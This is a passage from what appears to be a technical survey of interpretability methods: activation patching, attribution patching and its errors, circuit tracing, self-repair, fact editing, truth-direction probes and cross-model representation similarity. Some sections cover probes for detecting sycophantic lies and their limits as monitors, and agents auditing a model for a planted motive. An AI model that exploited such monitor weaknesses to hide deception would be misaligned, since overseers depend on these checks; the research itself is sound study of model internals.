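| Every site in the two best blocks (10 layers × 50 tokens each) | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| The 50 best sites | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |

The total is 34,000 passes, about 600 times fewer than the exhaustive search. The next step is to separate the attention heads from the MLP within the best sites, and the last is to look at single neurons or latents.

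A coarse search can miss real effects. A segment may contain one token that raises the answer's score and another that lowers it, so the segment seems to have no effect. Two segments may also matter only in combination. Patching in both directions catches some of these cases.

### Which depths to try first

The middle of the network is usually the best place to start. *Layer by Layer* (2025), by Skean and colleagues, tested the activations of every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Intermediate layers did better than the final one in every architecture tested, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a comparison of multilingual models in which the correlation between languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the network, then fell. Both results fit the Jacobian lens readings, in which abstract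 content appears from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth.

This range is too wide to identify a site, and a location found in one model may not carry over to another at the same relative depth. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, searched four models for the neurons that carry the verdict when the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect:

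| Model | Layers of the main neurons | Relative depth | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 19 and 20 of 32 | 59% and 63% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 and 33 of 42 | 67% and 79% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 and 24 of 28 | 79% and 86% | 54.9% |

Using Llama's relative depth to search Qwen would have meant starting around layer 16, six layers too early. These models are similar in size but come from different families. Depth may be more stable within a family, though the work on evaluation awareness in open-weight models found that its depth shifts with scale. A location from a small model helps decide where to look first in a large one, but the layer sweep takes so little compute that there is no reason to skip it.

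### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces millions of patches with an estimate. If m is the measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the estimated effect of patching a clean activation into the corrupted run is

(h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂m/∂h,

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. It assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one activation to the other. Each pair of prompts needs two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass, which gives the gradient at every site simultaneously. For 200 pairs, this makes 600 passes instead of 20 million. The same passes also cover every head and neuron. RelP, the method that found the small neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement, is a variant of this with a modified gradient.

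Researchers then patch the sites with the largest estimates and measure the actual effects. This exposes false positives, but sites whose effects the estimate missed are never patched. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such misses.

The first is saturation. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's attention score minus the second's is −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one. The weight on the first token then rises from 0.002 in the corrupted run to 0.88 in the clean one. Attribution patching predicts a rise of only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, because it uses the slope at −6, which is 0.0025. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for what comes after them, fixes this. For all heads together, it takes less computation than two more forward passes.

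The second cause is cancellation. If a component raises m by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, its real effect is 1. An estimate that exaggerates the indirect part by a quarter gives 5 − 5 = 0. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, and average the absolute values of the results. With 100 layers and 200 pairs, this adds 20,000 backward passes, but the total is still about a thousandth of the exhaustive search. They call the method with both corrections AtP*. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to calculate how large a missed effect could be.

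In tests on the heads and neurons of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most influential components with less compute than the other methods tested. Its estimates may be less accurate for whole layers or the residual stream, where a patch changes more at once. This is a good reason to use real patches for the coarse stages of the search and estimates for the fine ones.

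### How large the errors are

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patches for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance, and they were about twice as large as the real effects. More recent work measures the errors for attention heads. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to the component itself. They add the next term of the Taylor series,

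½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of m. For large patches they divide the change into several steps. The table shows the average error for the five most influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B, as a percentage of the range of the real effects.

| Task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
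| Choosing a larger number | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well for the first two tasks but barely works for facts. It also loses the main advantage of attribution patching, because each head needs its own second-order calculation, with additional backward passes. A real patch of the same head takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the correction.

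*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) is a follow-up that uses real patches to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The method patches a sample of components, takes the median error of their estimates and adds it to all the other estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, with 256 real patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Adding the same amount to every estimate does little to change their order, so the method helps more with measuring effects than with finding the top sites. A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts, and it cut the error of average effects on factual questions by 75 to 79%. Its benefit outweighs the extra computation only after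 a few thousand prompts, so it would not help in a search with 200 pairs.

### Tracing back from an output

The methods so far start with a concept or a pair of contrasting prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start with a single output and work backwards. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to rebuild the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones:

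ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ.

Here ŷ_ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ, and a₁, a₂ and so on are each layer's latents. Replacing all the MLPs with these reconstructions gives a "replacement model" made of latents.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. One latent's effect on another's input then equals the first latent's activation times a fixed weight. The resulting attribution graph has a node for every active latent and an arrow for every effect. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Following the arrows back from "DAG" leads to latents for words starting with D, A and G, and then to the three words in the name. Every latent on the path has a layer and a token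 position, so researchers can use the graph to find candidate sites without having to guess them beforehand.

Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold while losing roughly 20% of the explanation. The measured coverage before pruning is moderate:

- In an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
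- In one representative graph, latents rather than error nodes supplied 80% of the inputs to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output ran back to the prompt without passing through an error node.
- For pairs of latents, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent in the real model. Predictions were much worse many layers later.

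When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The most serious gap concerns attention. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Unusual text causes a different failure. For a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

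A graph can also put a computation in the wrong layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network that computes "(a or b, but not both) and (c or d, but not both)" in two steps, one per layer. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Training encourages this because it penalizes each additional active latent, but adds almost no penalty when an active latent writes to one more layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from latents in the first two layers, whereas ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, spread it evenly. There is no known circuit in Gemma to compare this with, but it would be unwise to rely on the depths in a cross-layer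 graph without patching the original model.

Ordinary transcoders treat each layer separately but give longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps in one example, compared with 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, builds graphs with either kind for models that already have trained transcoders.

### Concepts without a single location

Long paths arise partly because consecutive layers work on the same thing. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven latents, all representing Copenhagen. Several layers therefore represent Copenhagen in this case, and patching any one of them may understate their combined effect.

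Redundancy causes larger errors. GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so a search that removes one head at a time would underestimate the importance of each of them.

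Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have explained the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual heads in later layers, though the repair was incomplete.

To find the backups, Gong and colleagues ablate every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and score it by

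effect after removal − effect before removal.

An irrelevant head has little effect both times, while a backup matters only the second time. Ranking the heads by this score puts a known backup ahead of another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. Running AtP* in both conditions did almost as well, at 93.8%, and takes little enough compute to use on large models. The method needs a correct list of main heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the method did no better than chance.

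Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the backups switch on at all. They varied the signal of the main true-or-false neurons gradually, with strength λ = 1 for the normal value, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Most of the components had a negative γ, which makes them counterweights. For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 normally contributes −1 against the verdict. When the main neuron's signal disappears, it contributes +0.5 instead. If the main neuron had contributed 4, the verdict falls by only 2.5. The counterweight appears to compensate for the loss, although it responded to its input in the same way throughout.

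Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The 81 were chosen because their weights favour or suppress words for true and false, so these proportions may not hold in general. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same law. Whether or not the proportions hold elsewhere, the practical advice is to repeat the search without the main component after finding it.

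### Where a fact is and where one can change it

Researchers often look for a location so that they can change the model there. The best-known example is causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues developed for facts. It adds random noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. In an example about the Space Needle, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The fact is presumed to be in the layers whose restoration raises the probability again. Meng and colleagues used these results to choose a layer for ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer.

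Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J stated correctly, and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. At layer 6, the standard choice, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

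The contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. The last layer's failures therefore probably account for most of the variance, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, models and measures of success. Even when Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing effect added little explanatory power.

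This may be because tracing is used to find activations that carry the old answer, while an edit only has to put a new answer in the residual stream before the later layers process it. Edits at many different layers can do this.

Later work showed that the location does matter when the edit faces stricter tests. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, changed which sport a model associated with an athlete. They used probes, rather than output tracing, to find the layers where the athlete's sport first becomes readable, and edited only the MLPs there. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these edits held up better when the question was reworded as multiple-choice, and when the models were trained further on half of the old facts to test whether the other half would return. Edits at locations found by output tracing were often no better than training the whole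 model.

An edit can also change a model's answer to a direct question about a fact without changing how the model uses that fact in multi-step reasoning. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of direct questions about the new facts, but only 12.5% of questions that required a new fact as one of several steps.

The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the wording of the fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with one wording, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. How well tracing predicts the best layer for editing depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers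 was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, although three ways of locating the facts agreed with one another in both models.

None of these studies had ground truth for where the facts were stored. *LACUNA* (2026) provides it by choosing which parameters will store some knowledge before the model learns it, so that search results can be scored against those parameters.

### What changes in the largest models

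Many of the largest open models, such as DeepSeek R1, are mixtures of experts, and the router complicates both patching and attribution. A small patch can send a token to a different expert. Suppose the router scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 2.1, so it picks B. A patch that adds 0.2 to A's score switches experts and replaces B's whole output. The gradient doesn't reflect this change, because A had no influence on the output before the switch. The neurons in A also have no activation in the corrupted run, so attribution can't compute the difference between runs. One solution is to patch twice, once letting the router choose again and once keeping its original choices fixed. If the effect disappears when the choices are fixed, the concept works by selecting experts, and the search should move to the router's input.

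Outsiders cannot run the search on a model with closed weights, because patches and gradients both require access to the activations. They can work on open models and hope that the result carries over, but locations can differ widely even between models of the same size, as they did for the true-or-false neurons.

Language-model agents can do much of the routine work, since each stage ends with ranking candidates and choosing among them. They are also beginning to read attribution graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates the grouping of latents, but so far only for Gemma 2 2B and short factual prompts. Agents make it easy to run many tests, which increases the number of false positives. If an agent tests 100,000 sites that have no effect, with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it will wrongly flag about 100 of them. It should therefore choose sites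 using one set of prompts and report their effects on a second set that it did not see during the search. The agents that audited a model for a planted motive usually failed, which suggests that agents are still better at running a defined search than at deciding what to look for.

### A search for the true-or-false verdict

Suppose we want to find where Llama 3 8B represents its judgment of whether a statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues used a different method, but their results show the location our search should find. The model has 32 layers and 458,752 MLP neurons, so patching each neuron separately at a single token for 200 pairs would take about 92 million forward passes.

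1. **Define the measure.** Write pairs of statements that differ only in the claim, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Madrid", and ask for a verdict. The measure m is the score of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. We drop pairs that the model gets wrong, because they contain no working verdict to locate, and search at the last token, where the model answers.
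2. **Sweep the layers.** A difference of means at each layer takes 400 forward passes. We discard the layers before accuracy on new topics rises clearly above chance.
3. **Patch the residual stream.** Copying the last token's activation from one statement's run into the other's, one layer at a time, takes at most 6,400 passes. The effect has to reach 1 by the final layer, so we keep the layers over which it climbs.
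4. **Estimate the components.** Attribution patching covers all heads and neurons in these layers with 600 passes. We correct the heads for saturation and keep the 50 components with the largest estimates.
5. **Patch them for real.** This takes 10,000 passes. We keep only components that support the right verdict for both true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues found one such neuron, number 11,065 in layer 18. Giving it the value from the opposite statement reduced the total effect from 7.78 to 3.67.
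6. **Search again without it.** With the neuron held at the opposite value, another 600 passes show which components have become more important. One known counterweight is a neuron in layer 23, whose contribution rose from −0.10 to 0.25 over the range of strengths tested. This is far too small to account for the remaining 47% of the verdict, so we continue if we need a complete account, and stop if we only want a component to monitor.
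7. **Decide what to claim.** The neuron carries about half of the verdict for questions in this format. It does not follow that layer 18 stores the facts. To change what the model believes about the Colosseum, we would start a new search at the tokens that name it, in the earlier layers where its location first becomes readable.

The whole search takes about 18,000 passes, most of them in the fifth step.

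## Whether a representation holds across contexts, languages, models and further training

One neuron accounts for half of Llama 3 8B's true-or-false verdict on questions in a particular format. To test whether such a result holds more widely, researchers measure the same direction or latent under new conditions without refitting it. The change may be small, such as a new topic, or large, such as a different model, where the original coordinates have no meaning.

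### A truth direction on new statements

Most tests of this kind concern truth directions. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that another team's truth classifiers failed on negated statements. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark found that their own truth directions transferred to new topics and sentence structures. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated statements with a model in which the activation for a statement is roughly

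a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average for that kind of statement, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G always indicates truth, while t_P reverses its meaning when the statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained on them learns this sum. Negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the dot product of the sum and the difference is

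|t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and gives reversed answers if it is shorter.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether t_G or t_P is longer in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", which the probes classified almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes transferred well. A study of a single layer could therefore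 have found that the probes transfer well or that they fail completely, depending on the layer chosen.

A score far below chance suggests that a probe has learned something that reverses between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements. They scored close to chance on most of the datasets, but a classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned whether the larger number comes first. The published probes scored 7% and 55% on this pair of datasets, so the probe that scored 7% may have relied on the same cue.

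Harder statements cause a different failure. Poulis and colleagues gave the model claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on such sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 when the researchers asked the model whether the statement was correct. The model may not have computed the answers to these sums, in which case its activations would not encode whether the statements were true.

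Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the fitted direction nearly orthogonal to the one for the statement alone. But such instructions also improved some transfers. For example, adding an instruction raised the average AUROC on simple facts from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on sums with one operation.

### Different kinds of truth and lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, widened the test to definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these generally worked on the other four. They also collected two kinds of lies:

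- For sycophantic lies, the model first answered a science question by itself. It then saw the question again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer, and the researchers kept cases where it switched.
- For expectation-inverted lies, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the request.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. This resembles the "opposite day" result in Gemma, where the classifier's output tracked what suited the conversation.

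A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even when training on one domain fails to find it. But a single direction can also be a sum of separate detectors. If truth about history lies along one axis and truth about sycophancy along another, the diagonal between them will classify both but may fail on a third kind of lie. A better test of generality would leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and then test the probe on it. Earlier work by Liu and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because training on more than 40 varied datasets made truth probes robust to new tasks.

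Steering results fit the idea of a sum of general and domain-specific directions. Ying and colleagues separated the two kinds of direction in Llama 3.1 8B and added each to the model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction was therefore not the best one for changing answers, even though it detects the most kinds of falsehood, but both effects are small and factual questions favour directions learned from facts.

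They also explain why the angle between two probes is a poor guide to transfer. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, where the probe's weights make almost no difference. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, but weighting by the variances gives 0.83. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Computing it also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so we cannot use it to predict whether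 a monitor will catch a kind of lie for which nobody has examples.

### Another language

One can test whether a direction holds across languages by translating the evaluation texts and applying the direction unchanged. Accuracy may drop because of the translation or because the model performs worse in the second language, so a separate probe trained on text in that language is a useful comparison.

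There is good evidence that representations of different languages share some structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Moschella and colleagues that replaced each text's coordinates with its similarities to other texts. With this change, an encoder trained on English worked with a decoder trained on French.

There is less evidence for individual features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) searched a dictionary for 13 families of concepts, using eight matched pairs of texts for each. Most candidates failed because, on new text, they activated most strongly for a related topic instead of the concept. One of the six candidates they present responded to the same evaluative concept in both languages tested, although the dictionary had been trained on English. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge latent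 in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to images as well as text. These examples show that shared features exist, but not what fraction of a model's features are shared.

### The same model after further training

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so the two versions initially share the same coordinates, and one can apply a direction found in the original directly to the fine-tuned model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to 15 adapted versions of the model. On 200 new statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. However, the median detection rate was only 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a direction can survive further training and still be a weak detector when few false positives are allowed.

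Further training can also change how concepts relate to each other. Ying and colleagues trained separate truth probes for base models and their chat versions, then tested each probe on sycophantic lies in the same model. For Llama 70B and 8B, the AUROC was 0.74 in both base versions, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. They suggest that training models as assistants separates sycophancy from other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The two changes are correlated, but the comparison does not test whether one causes the other.

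Crosscoders look for changes without needing a list of concepts. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both versions and rebuilds both from one set of latents:

z = ReLU(W_base h_base + W_chat h_chat + b)

ĥ_base = D_base z + b_base and ĥ_chat = D_chat z + b_chat.

Each latent i therefore has two directions, one in each version, and their lengths indicate where the latent matters. The ratio

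|d_i,chat| / (|d_i,base| + |d_i,chat|)

is near 0.5 for a latent that both versions use equally, near 1 for one that appears only in the chat model, and near 0 for one that fine-tuning removed. Researchers can then read the texts that activate the latents near 1 to see what training added.

The shrinkage that a sparsity penalty causes in ordinary SAEs can make an old feature look new here. Suppose a latent has strength 1 and needs a direction of length 1 in the chat model but only 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty is 0.4 times the length, training chooses the base length s that minimises

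(0.15 − s)² + 0.4s.

The best value is s = 0, so the latent appears to be exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has a weak version of it. Ognev and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and colleagues on such artifacts. A TopK rule avoids this particular error, and probing the base model for the concept is a further check.

A dictionary may still be useful after fine-tuning if its encoder and decoder are retrained. Ognev and colleagues attached Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a dictionary learned from base models, training only a new encoder and decoder. It reconstructed activations as well as an SAE trained specifically for that model, with a ratio of 1.006. This result, from only one model, suggests that the old latents cover what the instruction-tuned model represents, but not that their directions stayed the same.

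### Comparing models that share no coordinates

The claim that two unrelated models "have the same representation" can mean three things. The models may arrange the same texts in a similar way, contain the same individual features, or use those features for the same purpose. The first does not imply the second, because rotating a representation preserves every distance between texts but changes the axes. The second does not imply the third, because two models might both represent that a text is French, while one uses this to choose its output language and the other only to predict names.

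Researchers usually measure the arrangement first, by running both models on the same n inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average activation and makes a table K of the dot products between all pairs of inputs in one model, and a table K′ for the other. It then compares the tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ²).

For each input, the mutual nearest-neighbour score finds the k closest other inputs in each model and calculates the share that appears in both lists, ignoring exactly how close they are. If 3 of the 10 nearest neighbours appear in both lists, the score for that input is 0.3. A third approach learns a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and measures how much variance it explains on new inputs. This is the natural choice for final layers, where models with equal predictions differ only by a linear map.

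These measures allow different transformations and have very different values for unrelated data. The last column assumes 1,024 inputs and independent random vectors with 4,096 dimensions.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score alone | Score for unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | About 0.80 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | Rotation, uniform scaling | About 0.01 |
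| Learned linear map | Any invertible linear map of the first model | Perfect on the inputs used to fit it, useless on new ones |

The CKA value is high because of the diagonals of the tables, which hold each vector's dot product with itself. These entries are large in both models, whatever the inputs mean. For n random vectors with d dimensions, the expected score is about d/(n + d). Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is usually weaker, but it still raises the scores of wide models.

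### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different data, including different media such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this shared model "Platonic" after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things, with photographs and captions as two kinds of shadow.

Their mathematical argument concerns models that learn which observations tend to occur together. For a common type of training, the ideal representation f satisfies

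f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and each identifies the event. Then two photographs occur together exactly as often as their captions do. Both models must therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only when each observation preserves all the information.

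Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more competent ones had more similar representations. They then used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions to compare vision models with language models. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this indicates strong or poor alignment.

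*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questioned whether the trend reflects the models themselves, showing that larger models get higher scores for two statistical reasons. First, measures such as CKA have a higher chance value when models are wider. Second, studies commonly report the best-scoring pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so their best score is higher by chance.

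Their remedy is to shuffle which caption belongs to which image, repeat the whole search over layers, and record the best score. After many shuffles, they take roughly the 95th percentile c and rescale the real score s to

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA. For mutual neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on who is near whom, but not on the overall geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence for convergence, though not evidence against it.

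A second criticism is that the dataset is too small. With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and two models may agree on them because the dataset contains no closer matches. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more candidates in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may then be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

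| Number of candidates | Agreement, k = 10 | Agreement, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew in the same way, so the measure alone does not explain the decline. Agreement between text and images also stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection. Text and image models therefore share broad categories but differ in their finer arrangement. Text-video and text-audio comparisons showed the same pattern.

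On ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models only up to 100 to 250 words per caption. Agreement then reached 83 to 92% of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by the ranking of all pairwise distances. Koepke and colleagues also checked Huh's trend on newer language models. Extrapolating the trend from scores on knowledge and reasoning tests predicted these models' similarity to vision models less accurately than using their average similarity.

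The choice of measure is a third point of dispute. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour identities locally with numerical distances globally, and so changed two things at once. They connected all 1,024 items by the shortest possible network, a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models have in common. This global score also rose with model capability. When they required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, the score fell sharply and the trend weakened, and the same happened for neighbours. A shared link counted with weight

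exp(−|log(D/D′)| / τ),

where D and D′ are the normalised distances. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39, and the average scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree.

This is a fair correction, but the tree may not be a very independent test. A minimum spanning tree consists largely of links between close items, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour scores. You et al. also used the same 1,024 pairs, so their result does not resolve the objection about fine structure.

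Even perfect agreement between models' representations would not settle Huh's claim that they converge to reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot determine what a representation is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align, but argues that representations cannot converge to reality as Huh describes it, because that reality is not itself a representation.

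### Translation without paired texts

If two models arrange texts similarly enough, it should be possible to match their spaces without knowing which vectors represent the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) does this for text encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector. Its method, vec2vec, gives each encoder an adapter into a shared space. Training without pairs relies partly on the constraint that a vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should return to where it started.

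When vec2vec translated embeddings from the encoder Granite into those of GTE, the correct text was the closest match 95% of the time, and its average rank was 1.18. A baseline that matched the two sets of embeddings by optimal transport almost never ranked the correct text first and placed it at rank 2,680 on average. The average cosine similarity with the correct embedding was nevertheless almost the same, at 0.87 for vec2vec and 0.85 for the baseline. A useless translation can therefore have a high cosine similarity if all the vectors point in similar directions.

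This is much stronger evidence of similar geometry than a neighbour score of 0.16, but the encoders all process text. A successful translation, like the linear map between final layers, doesn't show which directions are features.

### One dictionary for several models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared individual features across models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* by training separate SAEs and matching their latents by how similarly they activated. According to Ognev and colleagues, such matching needs a shared tokenizer and matches only a minority of latents. Some latents may go unmatched because of the SAEs rather than the models, since even two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds differ.

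A shared dictionary avoids the matching step. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) mapped the activations of four models into a common space and trained one SAE there, with 32 active latents. For any two models, the latents active on the same text had an overlap of about 0.6, meaning roughly 24 of the 32 were the same. A fifth model, OLMo, reached the same overlap although the SAE was not trained on its activations. One latent responded to numbers in every model shown, and another to nationalities.

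SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, gives each model its own encoder and decoder around a common set of latents. They trained it on four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families:

1. Divide each text into spans that end at the same place under all four tokenizers, and take each model's activation there.
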